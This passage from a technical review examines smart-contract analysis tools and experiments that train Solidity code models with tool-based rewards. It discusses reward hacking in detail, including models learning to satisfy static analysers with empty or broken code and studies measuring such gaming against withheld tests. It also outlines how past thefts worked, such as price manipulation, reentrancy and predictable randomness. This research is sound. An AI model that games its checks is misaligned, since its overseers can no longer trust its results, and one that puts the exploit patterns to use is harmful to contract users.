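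Wu and colleagues compared seven detectors that specialise in price manipulation. They left out Slither, Mythril and Oyente because none of them has a detector for it. The best of the seven, SmartCat, detected 139 of the 276 attacks, or 50.4%. However, SmartCat examines the attacker's contract and three of the others examine transactions, so none of these four could score a contract that nobody has attacked yet.

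The other three tools look for the flaw in the victim's code, so they could in principle supply a reward. GPTScan, which uses fixed rules to select functions and then has a language model judge them, caught 134 attacks, or 56% excluding the 36 for which it had no source code. Missing source code would not be a problem with newly written contracts. GPTScan raised false alarms on 54 of 441 reputable applications. DeFiTainter and PMDetector raised far fewer, 7 and 13, but caught only 96 and 87 attacks.

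Other thefts leave nothing in the Solidity code to find. The two largest in Gattermayer and colleagues' dataset, of $292 million and $285 million, began with compromised servers and compromised signing authority. In 46 of the 68 incidents for which they could find an earlier audit, the attack took a route that no audit had covered. This finding is about audits, and tools might still have helped in some of the 46 cases, because some auditors had not looked at the contract involved. The company behind the dataset also sells security reviews.

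### Telling a fuzzer what to look for

A fuzzer tests a stated property, so it doesn't need a rule for each type of mistake. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that let people state such properties might have prevented 47 of the 127 attacks they studied. They counted the attacks caused by missing checks or faulty logic and didn't run the tools, so the number is closer to an upper limit than a detection rate.

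Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing on-chain contracts with Echidna* demonstrates the approach on one real theft, in which Stax Finance lost tokens worth about $2.3 million in 2022. Its staking contract had a function for moving deposits from an older contract, but the function didn't check that the address the caller supplied was the older contract. An attacker could supply a contract of their own and receive credit for a deposit that never existed.

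Trail of Bits, the company that develops Echidna, ran the fuzzer on the blockchain's state from just before the theft. The engineers wrote a function that returned the attacker's current token balance minus the starting balance, and configured Echidna to maximize the result in at most a million test runs. Echidna tried random sequences of calls, kept the most profitable one and removed the calls that contributed nothing. It reproduced the theft without any description of the flaw.

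If the engineers had asked Echidna to look only for failed assertions, it could have run the same sequence of calls without reporting a problem. The contract had no assertion about where deposits came from, and every call in the theft succeeded. A fuzzer can therefore miss an attack because of the property it is told to check, even when its search is good enough to reach the attack. Still, this was a single attack, and the engineers already knew which contract to target, which functions to expose and which token to count.

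*Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) tests the idea more widely. It introduces Verite, a fuzzer that searches for profit, and runs it on 61 projects from DeFiHackLabs for up to 12 hours each. Verite measures profit by withdrawing everything the attacker has gained and selling it on exchanges for a major token. It made a profit on 29 projects, compared with 10 for ItyFuzz, an earlier fuzzer. ConFuzzius and another fuzzer, EF/CF, found nothing, which the paper attributes to the fact that neither models tokens or the markets where people trade them.

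Verite lost 13 of its 29 successes when its developers replaced its accounting with a simple check of one token balance. Some of its attacks had worked, but the simpler check missed the gain. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the property from that of the search, because Verite also uses the measured profit to guide that search. The search is often the obstacle. Of the 32 projects on which Verite failed, 17 required something hard to guess, such as a particular number or address, and 9 needed more computing time.

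Verite also found attacks that the thieves had not used. For example, the thief who attacked a token called SUT bought tokens at a fixed price that was too low and resold them elsewhere. Verite found that the contract also divided the requested amount by 10¹⁸ before multiplying by the price. Solidity discards remainders when dividing, so anyone who asked for fewer than 10¹⁸ units paid nothing. If a model wrote a contract that corrected the price but kept this rounding error, the contract would pass a replay of the recorded theft, though running a fuzzer on the same fork might catch the error.

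Tools that write exploits have improved the most since the 2024 study. *EvoPoC* (2026) gives a language model structured knowledge about past flaws, has it plan an attack, and uses a solver to discard impossible plans before running the attack in Foundry. On 52 past attacks, ItyFuzz reproduced 10, Verite 25 and EvoPoC 50, though EvoPoC's figure seems to combine results from several language models. On the full set of 88 attacks, EvoPoC reproduced 85 in total, and the best single model reproduced 79. All of these attacks were public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

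Even strong tools can miss simple flaws. EvoPoC failed to reproduce the SafeMoon theft, which exploited the unprotected `burn` function, because its analysis focused on risks from the contract's proxy. Verite found a way to profit from SafeMoon, but its exploit earned about $10,500, compared with the thief's $8.6 million.

Profit is a convenient property to base a reward on because the same definition works for every contract. But measuring it requires markets, which a newly written contract lacks unless the researcher creates them. A reward based on profit would also miss purely destructive attacks. In 2017, an attacker destroyed a library contract that Parity's wallets depended on, freezing about 500,000 ether.

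### Limits learned from past transactions

Another way to obtain properties is to learn them from a contract's past transactions. In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built Trace2Inv, which does this with 23 invariant templates. A template might be "no withdrawal may exceed some amount", and Trace2Inv fills in the amount from the contract's history. They tested it on 42 contracts hit by 27 attacks, using the first 70% of each contract's transaction history to learn the limits and the remaining 30% to count false alarms.

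The theft of about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance in October 2020 is one of their examples. Harvest accepted deposits of USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and issued a token called fUSDC in return. The attacker pushed up the price of USDC on the exchange that Harvest used as its price reference, deposited 49.98 million USDC and received too much fUSDC. After reversing the price change, the attacker redeemed the fUSDC for 50.30 million USDC, then repeated the cycle twice in the same transaction.

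This was an oracle attack, a type for which none of the five older tools had a detector. But it looked very different from ordinary use, raising the total supply of fUSDC from 127.58 million to 179.04 million, higher than it had ever been. Capping the supply at 160 million would have made each cycle unprofitable without stopping any earlier transaction. Allowing only ordinary accounts to withdraw would also have worked, since the attacker needed a contract to carry out the steps.

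The best single template blocked 18 of the 27 attacks, and combinations of templates blocked up to 23. The combination with the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.28% of legitimate transactions, blocked 20 attacks (74.1%).

Chen and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the guards, and judged that the guards they examined would still make the attack impossible or unprofitable in 84% of cases. But such guards limit what an attacker can do with the original mistake without fixing it. Trace2Inv also needs a transaction history, so it could help with a withheld test only where the model's code replaces an old contract.

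Templates can cover only some invariants. In audits of 63 projects, Chen and colleagues found 2,181 invariants that programmers had written into their contracts, and only 826 fitted a general category. Of the rest, 1,098 were each specific to one project, so someone who understands that project has to think of them.

### Using the misses as a baseline

Training a model on a tool's results changes the code that the tool analyses, so the tool's detection rate may change too. Slither detected 11 of 13 reentrancy attacks on human-written code, but a model rewarded for clean reports might learn to write forms of reentrancy that Slither does not detect.

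GPTScan's failure on the WSM token suggests how that could happen. WSM's `fetchPrice` function took its price straight from an exchange, which let an attacker manipulate it. GPTScan uses a list of function names and keywords to decide which functions its language model should examine. Neither `fetchPrice` nor the exchange function it called was on the list, so the language model never examined the flawed function. WSM's programmers presumably chose the name innocently, but a model rewarded for a clean report from GPTScan could learn to avoid the listed names without making its contracts any safer. A retrospective study can reveal this gap, but testing whether a model would exploit it requires a training experiment.

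The studies can also help researchers choose attacks for a withheld test. If the reward comes from Slither, reentrancy attacks are a better check for gaming than price manipulation attacks, because Slither usually catches reentrancy in human code, whereas price manipulation attacks will mostly measure what it already misses. But the older sample has only 13 reentrancy attacks, so researchers would need to find more or write variants before they could measure a modest change.

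## Training experiments that reward code for passing analysis tools

Researchers have also trained Solidity models on the results of analysis tools, but only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. SmartCoder-R1 is the best one to check for gaming of the tools, because it is the most fully documented and was trained with reinforcement learning.

### SmartCoder-R1

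Yu and colleagues built SmartCoder-R1 from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open programming model, in three stages. First they continued its general training on 186,397 Ethereum contracts and 100,000 samples of other code, mathematics and text. Then they fine-tuned it on 7,998 worked examples, each with an existing contract, a request for one function, a chain of reasoning about security, and the finished function. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted the examples, and security experts corrected or removed the bad ones. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on a separate set of 1,691 samples.

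In the third stage, the model writes eight answers to each request, and each answer earns

R = 0.3 × (compiles) + 0.5 × (passes the security check) + 0.2 × (has the right format)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The right format is at least three steps of reasoning followed by the code. The security check uses regular expressions, which are text patterns, and static analysis scripts, and it covers both the reasoning and the code. It looks for known mistakes such as paying before updating a record or leaving out an owner-only restriction. Yu and colleagues made it deliberately strict, preferring false alarms to missed flaws. Training then favours answers that score above the average of their group of eight.

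Nothing in the reward tests whether the function does what the request asked. Assuming the format is right, the possible rewards are:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles, passes the security check, does the job | 1.0 |
| Compiles, passes the security check, does the wrong thing | 1.0 |
| Does not compile, passes the security check | 0.7 |
| Compiles, fails the security check | 0.5 |

By this formula, code that cannot run earns more than a working function that sets off one false alarm.

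Checking the reasoning has risks too, because a model can mention a security rule without making its code safer. Yu and colleagues compare SmartCoder-R1 with DeepSeek-R1 on a function that lets a contract's owner give up control. They credit SmartCoder-R1 with deeper security awareness because its reasoning cites the usual protection against reentrancy and its code writes the log entry before clearing the owner's address. But a function that only writes a log entry and clears an address never calls another contract, so reentrancy is impossible in either order.

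### What reinforcement learning changed

The test set had 756 functions from 289 deployed contracts. SmartCoder-R1's code compiled for 87.70% of them. For 80.16% it compiled and counted as secure, and for 50.53% it also passed the unit tests. The code for about 224 functions (29.63%) therefore counted as secure but failed the unit tests.

This gap does not prove gaming. GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, has a gap of 27.91 points on the same functions. A better test is whether the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues trained enough partial versions of the model to check:

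| Training | Secure | Secure and functional | Gap (points) | Gap as share of secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 64.81% | 20.37% | 44.44 | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 73.02% | 31.75% | 41.27 | 57% |
| Continued training and fine-tuning | 68.52% | 24.21% | 44.31 | 65% |
| All three stages | 80.16% | 50.53% | 29.63 | 37% |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in both comparisons. If the model had learned to collect the reward with empty or useless functions, the gap should have widened. It is less clear why more of the functions worked. The share that passed the unit tests, secure or not, rose from 32.67% to 53.84% when Yu and colleagues added the third stage, although the reward did not depend on passing those tests and the compile rate rose by less than four points.

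The model could also have gamed the reward by writing functions that work but contain flaws the checks do not detect. To judge security at test time, Yu and colleagues ran Slither and had experts review 100 snippets, starting with those that had the most severe warnings. Such a review can rule out false alarms, but it will find few flaws in code that Slither passed. Slither is a different program from the scripts in the reward, but both look for known patterns, including reentrancy and missing access control, so they probably miss many of the same flaws.

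Reentrancy was also the most common flaw left in SmartCoder-R1's output, accounting for 48 of 147 issues, even though the reward included an explicit check for it. Yu and colleagues do not report whether the functions with this flaw passed that check. If they did, the model was writing reentrancy in forms that the reward's scripts miss, which could be a sign of gaming. Otherwise, the model hadn't finished learning to avoid it. Running the scripts on the 83 functions that had issues would show which is true.

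Six other sets of weights all produced less secure code, with 13.91% to 19.14% of compiled code counted as vulnerable, compared with 8.60% for the chosen weights. Raising the security weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share to 15.28%. This looks like gaming, since more pressure on one check led to worse results on another, but lowering the weight also made security worse, and no repeated runs show how much of this is chance. The comparison used the same test functions as the main results, so if it also guided the choice of weights, the headline figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

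### Preference training with Slither's labels

Peng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which needs no scoring during training. The model gets a request with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair, the standard loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(b × (c − r))

Here c and r are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as c increases relative to r.

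Peng and colleagues add two terms to this, one for gas and one for security:

R_gas = gas(rejected) − gas(chosen)

R_safe = safe(chosen) − safe(rejected)

L_total = L_DPO − 0.5 × (R_gas + R_safe)

The value of "safe" is 1 if an answer counts as secure and 0 otherwise, and Slither supplies the security analysis.

As written, the terms added to reward security cannot affect what the model learns. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, but the gas and safety values are fixed labels on each pair and don't depend on those parameters, so L_total and L_DPO have the same gradient. For example, if the chosen answer is safe, the rejected one is not, and both use the same gas, the loss is 0.5 lower for every possible model. Unless the code does something the equations leave out, Slither influenced the training only through the choice of pairs, and just 533 of the 7,586 pairs were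 included for security.

This makes the results hard to explain. Peng and colleagues' method reached 62.5% on the security measure, while ordinary fine-tuning followed by preference optimization reached 48.7%. The two versions also organised their training differently, which might account for some of the difference. But in a separate experiment on the amount of training data, Peng and colleagues' method scored only 30.5% on security with the full dataset. Its correctness and gas scores in that experiment are identical to those of the ordinary version in the first comparison, so one of the tables may contain a mistake.

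Since Slither also graded the results, this is a weaker test than SmartCoder-R1's. The paper's main code example is also doubtful. A baseline model wrote a token transfer that updates both balances and then notifies the receiving contract. The paper labels this as vulnerable to reentrancy, although updating the balances first is the standard protection. The paper's own model leaves out the notification, which rules out reentrancy but also removes a feature.

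*SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping team, used the tools to filter training data. A large model writes a contract, gets unit-test results and Slither's findings, and revises the code for up to 50 rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on the sessions that ended with all tests passing and no serious findings. An empty contract is a poor strategy here because it would fail the unit tests. Slither was again the measure of security, and the contracts written with GPT-5-Mini had 39.77% fewer findings than the human-written originals.

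However, GPT-5-Mini without tool feedback did even better on this measure, with 57.14% fewer findings than the matching originals. Only 26 of its 81 files compiled, and its code passed just 14.06% of the unit tests. The researchers attribute its low count to how few files compiled and to missing functionality. A count of findings is therefore weak evidence of security unless the contracts being compared do the same job.

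Filtering also passes a tool's mistakes on to the model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that repairs software. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described. A model trained on such examples can learn wrong solutions without searching for a loophole.

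### Program analysis as a reward in other languages

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained to write Python using a program analyser's verdict alone, unit tests alone, or both together. This kind of comparison is missing for Solidity. In early runs with the analyser alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain no flaws to report.

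One of their test sets, APPS+, consists of programming puzzles, with an analyser that checks for problems such as missing type labels. When the reward came from the analyser alone, the unit tests were a withheld test. The following figures, calculated from their results, give the share of analyser-approved programs that failed the unit tests:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on analyser alone | Trained on analyser and unit tests |
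|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 77% | 96% | 70% |
| 3 billion | 30% | 53% | 43% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 43% | 33% |

When the analyser's approval was the only reward, the share of approved programs that failed the unit tests rose at every model size, but only the smallest model clearly got worse at programming. After training, the analyser approved 99.81% of the smallest model's programs, while the proportion passing the unit tests fell from 19.65% to 4.43%. In the largest model, that proportion barely changed, from 58.96% to 56.45%. Before training, the analyser approved only 16% of the largest model's programs, probably answers to easier puzzles, and afterwards it approved 94%. The addition of answers to harder puzzles could explain why the share of approved programs that failed rose from 32% to 43%, even if the model wasn't gaming the analyser.

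Training on unit tests alone caused the opposite problem. On tasks that involved database queries, the largest model's success rate on the unit tests rose from 64.71% to 87.06%, but the share of its programs that the analyser classified as safe fell from 88.24% to 5.88%. When trained with both rewards, the model scored 85.88% on the tests and 100% on the analyser, whose results had been part of the reward.

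Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that static analysers are poorly suited to scoring code during reinforcement learning because the tools cover a fixed list of flaws and languages, they are too slow to score thousands of answers at each training step, and many need complete code that compiles, while models often write single functions.

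The first reason applies fully to Solidity, because few real attacks fall within the tools' scope. The second matters less for Slither than for symbolic executors and fuzzers, which can run for an hour or more on one contract. The third is the easiest to get around, because a researcher can put the new function inside its original contract and compile the whole contract, as Yu and colleagues did.

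Wu, Du and colleagues replaced the analyser with a language model trained to detect flaws. It caught 81% of the vulnerable code on four benchmarks, but about four in ten of its warnings were false, so it too makes mistakes that the code-writing model could learn to exploit. To discourage empty answers, they compared each answer's length and structure with what the code-writing model wrote before training. Under their formula, a secure answer with the same length and structure as the original earns 8 points, an insecure one of similar length earns 2, and an empty one earns −3. A broken program with the right length and structure would still score well.

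They also tested two earlier methods for training models to write secure code, ProSec and SafeCoder. One of their benchmarks, CyberSecEval, checks code against rules for insecure patterns. The other, CWEval, runs the code against tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with their own method, SecCoderX, in the last row:

| Training | Safe on CyberSecEval | Safe on CWEval | Functional score on CWEval |
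|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.53% | 33.61% | 60.17% |
| ProSec | 69.25% | 27.35% | 48.63% |
| SafeCoder | 67.93% | 19.49% | 41.31% |
| SecCoderX | 69.40% | 38.66% | 56.09% |

All three methods appear to help about equally on CyberSecEval, which relies on pattern rules, but on CWEval the two earlier ones, ProSec and SafeCoder, left the model worse than it was without training. The same happened with both other models in the study. Broken programs probably explain much of the drop, since nearly all the answers CWEval counted as safe also worked.

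### Gaming caught by withheld tests

None of these experiments was designed to measure how often a model exploits a faulty score. Other researchers have measured this in general programming by deliberately building the fault into training and withholding a reliable set of tests.

*Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles with a scoring system that a program could interfere with to collect the reward without solving the puzzle. The researchers never told the model about this flaw. Before training, the model gamed the score, or tried to, 0.09% of the time. In every training run, it discovered the flaw within about 100 steps. Afterwards it gamed 79% of the evaluation problems, meaning that its answers satisfied the faulty score but failed the full tests. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but still tried to interfere with the scoring. A model trained on the same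 puzzles without the flaw gamed almost none.

The researchers could prevent the gaming by penalising every answer that the full tests exposed. With a detector that was right only 90% of the time, gaming still averaged 15%. However, tests used to penalise answers are no longer withheld.

Gaming does not always appear so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of scoring flaw, plus a secure scorer for comparison. Larger models from the same Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits, possibly because the flaws varied from problem to problem. In *Steering RL Training*, every problem had the same flaw. An analyser used as a reward is more like that, since it misses the same kinds of bug in every contract.

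Many of the apparent exploits that EleutherAI recorded were ordinary bugs that the weaker scorer had too few tests to catch, rather than gaming.

A model that learns to game its reward may also game new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed 3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, before training, and 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a different environment that could be gamed. On HumanEval, the model used a different trick from the one it had learned in training. So a Solidity model that learns to game one analysis tool might also game others, including tools not used in its reward.

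*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses another kind of withheld test, with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An honest solution cannot pass, so any pass is evidence of gaming. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks it could game, and found that earlier training meant to give it a good character did not prevent gaming. For Solidity, researchers could ask for contracts that need a pattern Slither always flags, then inspect any that get a clean report.

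Reading a model's work is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the best model scored only 63% at detecting reward hacking in records of coding sessions, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### The missing Solidity experiment

No published study appears to train a Solidity generator on tool verdicts and then test it against withheld historical attacks. The closest ones compare as follows:

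| Study | What guided the training | What judged security afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, SmartCoder-R1 | Text patterns and static scripts | Slither, with expert review of 100 snippets |
| Peng and colleagues | Pairs of functions, some chosen for security | Slither |
| Chen and colleagues, SolAgent | Sessions filtered by unit tests and Slither | Slither |

*RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent generator, uses no tool verdicts. It trains models to prefer a real contract over a deliberately damaged copy, such as one whose withdrawal function is missing its owner check. This seems a promising way to teach models about missing checks, which static analysers handle badly. But it scores the results only by similarity to the original contract. In the paper's own example, the damaged contract differs from the original by one line, so it would score very well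 even though anyone could empty it.

*SmartEval* comes closer to an independent check. Its generator revises contracts using a language model's audit, and Slither, which plays no part in the revisions, then examines them. The average number of findings per contract fell from 6.4 to 3.6. This is better evidence than results from a tool that also guided the changes, but the process doesn't train the generator, and Slither analyzes contracts without attacking them.

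The gap has practical causes. Wang and colleagues chose a method that doesn't run the code partly because many real contracts depend on imports, compiler versions and deployment settings that their dataset lacks. Replaying an attack requires all of these too.

Yu and colleagues have much of what the experiment needs, including the model before and after reinforcement learning and a method for placing generated functions in deployed contracts and running unit tests on them. They would have to add functions from contracts that thieves attacked and replay the attacks on the code each version of the model writes. They would also have to check the 186,397 contracts from the first stage of training for the attacked code. Their filter removes near-identical functions, but a model could still have learned from a modified copy of an attacked contract or from a later, repaired version.

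## Repair experiments that compare a detector's verdict with a working exploit

Automatic repair is the closest substitute for the missing training experiment. Many repair tools change a flawed contract, run a detector on the result and keep the change once the detector stops reporting the flaw. Training a model with a reward from such a tool selects code in a similar way. Researchers can then attack the repaired contracts to measure how often an exploit still works after the detector stops reporting the flaw.

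*SCPatcher* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair tool that relies on a detector's verdict. The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a patch with the help of similar functions from 5,000 published contracts, and Slither checks the result. If the patch fails, the model reasons through the problem step by step and tries again. On 200 flawed contracts, the first stage alone repaired 147, and both stages together repaired 163 (81.5%). A contract counts as repaired if Slither no longer reports the flaw, and Li and colleagues warn that their patches may overfit to static detectors. The second stage's 16 additional patches may therefore have fixed the flaws or only stopped Slither from reporting them.

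Iranmanesh and colleagues use the term "oracle-reuse problem" for using the same oracle to guide a repair and to judge it. In software testing, an oracle is the means of deciding whether a program has passed.

Repair tools start from a complete contract and mostly make small edits, so they have fewer ways than a model writing new code to satisfy a detector without removing the flaw. A repair experiment may therefore underestimate how much a trained generator would game its reward.

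### Seven tools and 91 exploits

Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus (2025), in *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?*, tested seven repair tools against working attacks. They started from SmartBugs-Curated, a collection of 143 contracts with labelled flaws, tried to write an exploit for each by hand, and succeeded for 91. They named the set of exploits sb-heists. Unlike the files in DeFiHackLabs, these exploits run on a local test chain and do not re-enact documented thefts. For each exploit, they also wrote a functional check that uses the contract legitimately, to test whether a repair preserves normal use as well as whether it stops the attack.

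sGuard, sGuard+ and TIPS repair contracts by inserting prepared templates, such as a lock that prevents a function from being called again before it finishes. SmartFix searches possible edits and tests them with a verifier. SolGPT gives Slither's warnings to a language model and asks it for a repair. Elysium and SmartShield edit the compiled bytecode.

The study ran each tool's own detector again after the repair, and separately ran the exploits:

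| Tool | Contracts cleared by the tool's own detector | Exploits stopped |
|---|---|---|
| sGuard | 2 of 35 | 30 of 91 |
| sGuard+ | 70 of 70 | 44 of 91 |
| SmartFix | 48 of 51 | 48 of 91 |
| SolGPT | 88 of 97 | 67 of 91 |
| TIPS | 81 of 82 | 45 of 91 |
| Elysium | 52 of 52 | 29 of 91 |
| SmartShield | 38 of 59 | 26 of 91 |

The detector and exploit columns have different denominators, so the sGuard+ row does not show that half of its patches passed the detector without stopping the exploit. The detector column covers only contracts in which the tool had found the labelled flaw, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The exploit column covers every contract with a working exploit, including those in which the tool never found the flaw.

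The detector column also favors tools with more patches per contract, because a contract counts as cleared if at least one of its patches passed the detector. SolGPT wrote 552 patches for 139 contracts and TIPS wrote 242 for 140, while sGuard+ and SmartFix had only one patch per contract.

sGuard's result shows the opposite error. Its detector looks for unsafe sequences of low-level instructions and ignores any protective code that the tool has added, so it still flagged 33 of the 35 contracts. Yet sGuard stopped 25 of the 26 reentrancy exploits. sGuard+ uses similar templates with a different detector, which cleared every contract. If a model's reward came from sGuard's detector, adding a correct guard would earn it almost nothing.

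### Undetected flaws

To compare detection with repair fairly, Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus also calculated both rates on the same 91 contracts:

| Tool | Flaw detected before repair | Exploit stopped | Functional check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| sGuard | 33% | 33% | 1% |
| sGuard+ | 47% | 48% | 0% |
| SmartFix | 53% | 53% | 4% |
| SolGPT | 62% | 74% | 8% |
| TIPS | 52% | 49% | 1% |
| Elysium | 44% | 32% | 29% |
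| SmartShield | 54% | 29% | 23% |

For the tools that edit source code, most of the shortfall comes from flaws they never detected. sGuard+ detected 43 of the 91 flaws and stopped 44 exploits, one of them by chance when it repaired a different type of flaw in the same contract. The other 47 exploits still worked, which nearly matches the 48 flaws it missed. The detector never reported those flaws, so these can't be cases where a patch removed the warning but left the flaw exploitable.

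These figures are totals, so some errors could cancel out. A tool might fail to repair a few flaws it had detected and stop the same number of other exploits by accident. The close match for sGuard, sGuard+, SmartFix and TIPS makes it unlikely that this happened often.

SolGPT stopped about 11 more exploits than it had detected flaws, because the language model changed code that Slither had not warned about. The model may have learned in training what safe Solidity looks like. Its training data may also have included repaired versions of these public contracts, though Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus know of no systematic collection of such repairs.

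The results depend heavily on the type of flaw. Each of the five source-code tools stopped 25 or 26 of the 26 reentrancy exploits, but they differed widely on the other 65 exploits. sGuard stopped 5 of those, sGuard+ 19, TIPS 20, SmartFix 22 and SolGPT 42. Chaliasos and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real attacks, where the tools they tested detected only reentrancy attacks.

Differences in scope also explain much of the gap between these results and the tools' published success rates. Zhu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Error Propagation in Chain-of-Thought*, quote rates of 94.8% for SmartFix and 65.4% for sGuard, whereas here SmartFix stopped 53% of exploits and sGuard 33%. Of the flaw types in the exploit set, the stated scope of both tools includes only reentrancy, access control and arithmetic flaws. On the 55 exploits of those types, SmartFix stopped 87% and sGuard 55%,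 which is still below the published rates but much closer to them.

AI agents seem to have the same difficulty finding flaws. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 120 flaws from projects on Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find bugs. It grades patches with a two-sided check, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). EVMbench's developers tested 14 agent configurations and concluded that finding flaws was a bigger obstacle than repairing them.

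### Repairs guided by a checker

SmartFix gives a small indication of what happens when a system learns to satisfy a checker. Zhu and colleagues explain that it uses the verifier's feedback to learn which edits are likely to pass, then tries those first. This resembles training on a tool reward, yet the number of exploits SmartFix stopped matched the number of flaws it had detected. That is mildly reassuring, but SmartFix chooses from a limited set of edits, while a language model can write anything, including code that its developers never thought to rule out.

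RLRep, a repair tool trained with reinforcement learning, would have been a better test because its reward depends partly on vulnerability detectors. Its developers used 853 contracts for training and testing and report that 54.97% of its recommended repairs were correct. Running the sb-heists exploits on those repairs would have shown how well they resist real attacks. Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus wanted to include RLRep but could not get it to run.

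The same exploits might also be usable for testing some of SCPatcher's patches, since Li and colleagues took part of their sample from SmartBugs. The contracts that passed Slither only after the second stage would be the most informative to test. If exploits succeeded against those more often than against the others, the second stage would have selected for patches that pass Slither without removing the flaw.

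### Bytecode repairs that break the contract

Undetected flaws explain only part of the shortfall for the two bytecode tools. Elysium detected 40 of the 91 flaws but stopped only 29 exploits, and SmartShield detected 49 but stopped 26. Elysium's own detector cleared all 52 contracts in its column, so its patches at first appear to be the study's best example of repairs that a detector wrongly accepts.

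The functional checks suggest a different explanation. Elysium's patches failed these checks on 26 contracts, and the study lists none of the 26 reentrancy exploits as stopped by Elysium. Those exploits probably target the same 26 contracts. If so, Elysium may have blocked the attacks, but only by damaging functions that honest users needed, and its score of zero is right.

Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus attribute the damage to the lack of context in bytecode. Compilation removes variable names and much of the structure that would help a tool infer what a contract is meant to do, so a low-level edit can easily change its behaviour. SmartShield's patches failed the functional check on 21 contracts. Its own detector flagged some unsuccessful repairs, still reporting the flaw in 21 of the 59 contracts in SmartShield's column, but these may not be the same 21 that failed the functional check.

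The bytecode tools also stopped exploits of some types of flaw that they do not claim to repair. These made up six of Elysium's 29 successes and four of SmartShield's 26. The edits may have disturbed some detail that the exploit relied on without fixing the flaw. Elysium's successes include three exploits that depend on predictable random numbers, and for that type of flaw a failed exploit turned out to be poor evidence of a repair.

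### Patches that stop an exploit without a proper repair

A template can apply the standard fix for reentrancy and still ruin the contract. TIPS produced this patch, shown here in slightly simplified form:

```solidity
function withdrawBalance() {
    userBalance[msg.sender] = 0;
    if (!(msg.sender.call.value(userBalance[msg.sender])())) {
        throw;
    }
}
```

The original function paid the user and then set the balance to zero. TIPS moved the line that zeroes the balance to the top. The same repair works for the `withdraw` function at the start of this report because `withdraw` has already copied the amount into a variable called `owed`. The function TIPS repaired reads the balance again when it makes the payment. By then the balance is zero, so the function pays neither the attacker nor anyone else.

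SmartFix repaired the same flaw by saving the balance in a temporary variable, clearing the record, and then paying the saved amount. Both patches stop the exploit and change the record before making the payment, which is the order a reentrancy detector checks for, so only the functional check distinguishes them.

A two-sided check can also approve a bad patch. The contracts with bad randomness pick something like a lottery winner by hashing public data. Suppose the winning number is a hash of the block number. An attacker's contract can compute the same hash in the same transaction and enter only when it will win. Every patch of this kind the researchers reviewed only changed the hash function. The exploit failed because it still calculated the old hash, and the functional check passed because honest players could still play. But an attacker could read the new code and update the exploit.

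In its overall results, the study counts each of the four bad-randomness exploits as stopped by at least one tool. That is true of the exploits as written, but it is weak evidence that the flaw has been removed. An agent attacking the patched lottery, as in the experiments of Iranmanesh and colleagues, would have a good chance of noticing that it only needed to change the hash.

A patch and an exploit can also make each other seem correct. Andersson and colleagues accept a generated exploit as correct if it succeeds against the original contract and fails against the developers' patched version. If a lottery's patch changed only the hash function, the old exploit would fail against it and be accepted as correct. That failure would also make the patch seem correct, even though neither result would show that the lottery was safe.

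Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus had three experts review 111 patches by hand. The sample included ten random patches from each source-code tool and up to ten for each type of flaw. All 111 stopped their exploits, and the reviewers judged 108 of them (97%) correct. They found no patch that introduced a new vulnerability.

The three incorrect patches had passed incomplete functional checks. Two changed how a contract behaved when it called other contracts that were missing from the dataset. The third replaced `delegatecall` with an ordinary call in a proxy. `delegatecall` runs another contract's code on the caller's storage, which a proxy needs to update its balances. An ordinary call would update the other contract's storage instead.

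The 97% applies only to patches that had already stopped an exploit, so it measures how reliable a pass is, not how often the tools succeed. It is also somewhat too high, because the reviewers seem to have accepted bad-randomness patches that only changed the hash function. None of the three patches they marked incorrect was for bad randomness.

Zhu and colleagues use human review instead of exploits to judge repairs. Their repair tool uses Slither to locate the relevant code, and people then review the patches that compile. On 50 flaws from Code4rena, they counted 62% of first attempts as successful. Human reviewers aren't limited to Slither's fixed list of patterns, but a working exploit would still be a useful check on their judgement.

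### Labelled flaws that nobody could exploit

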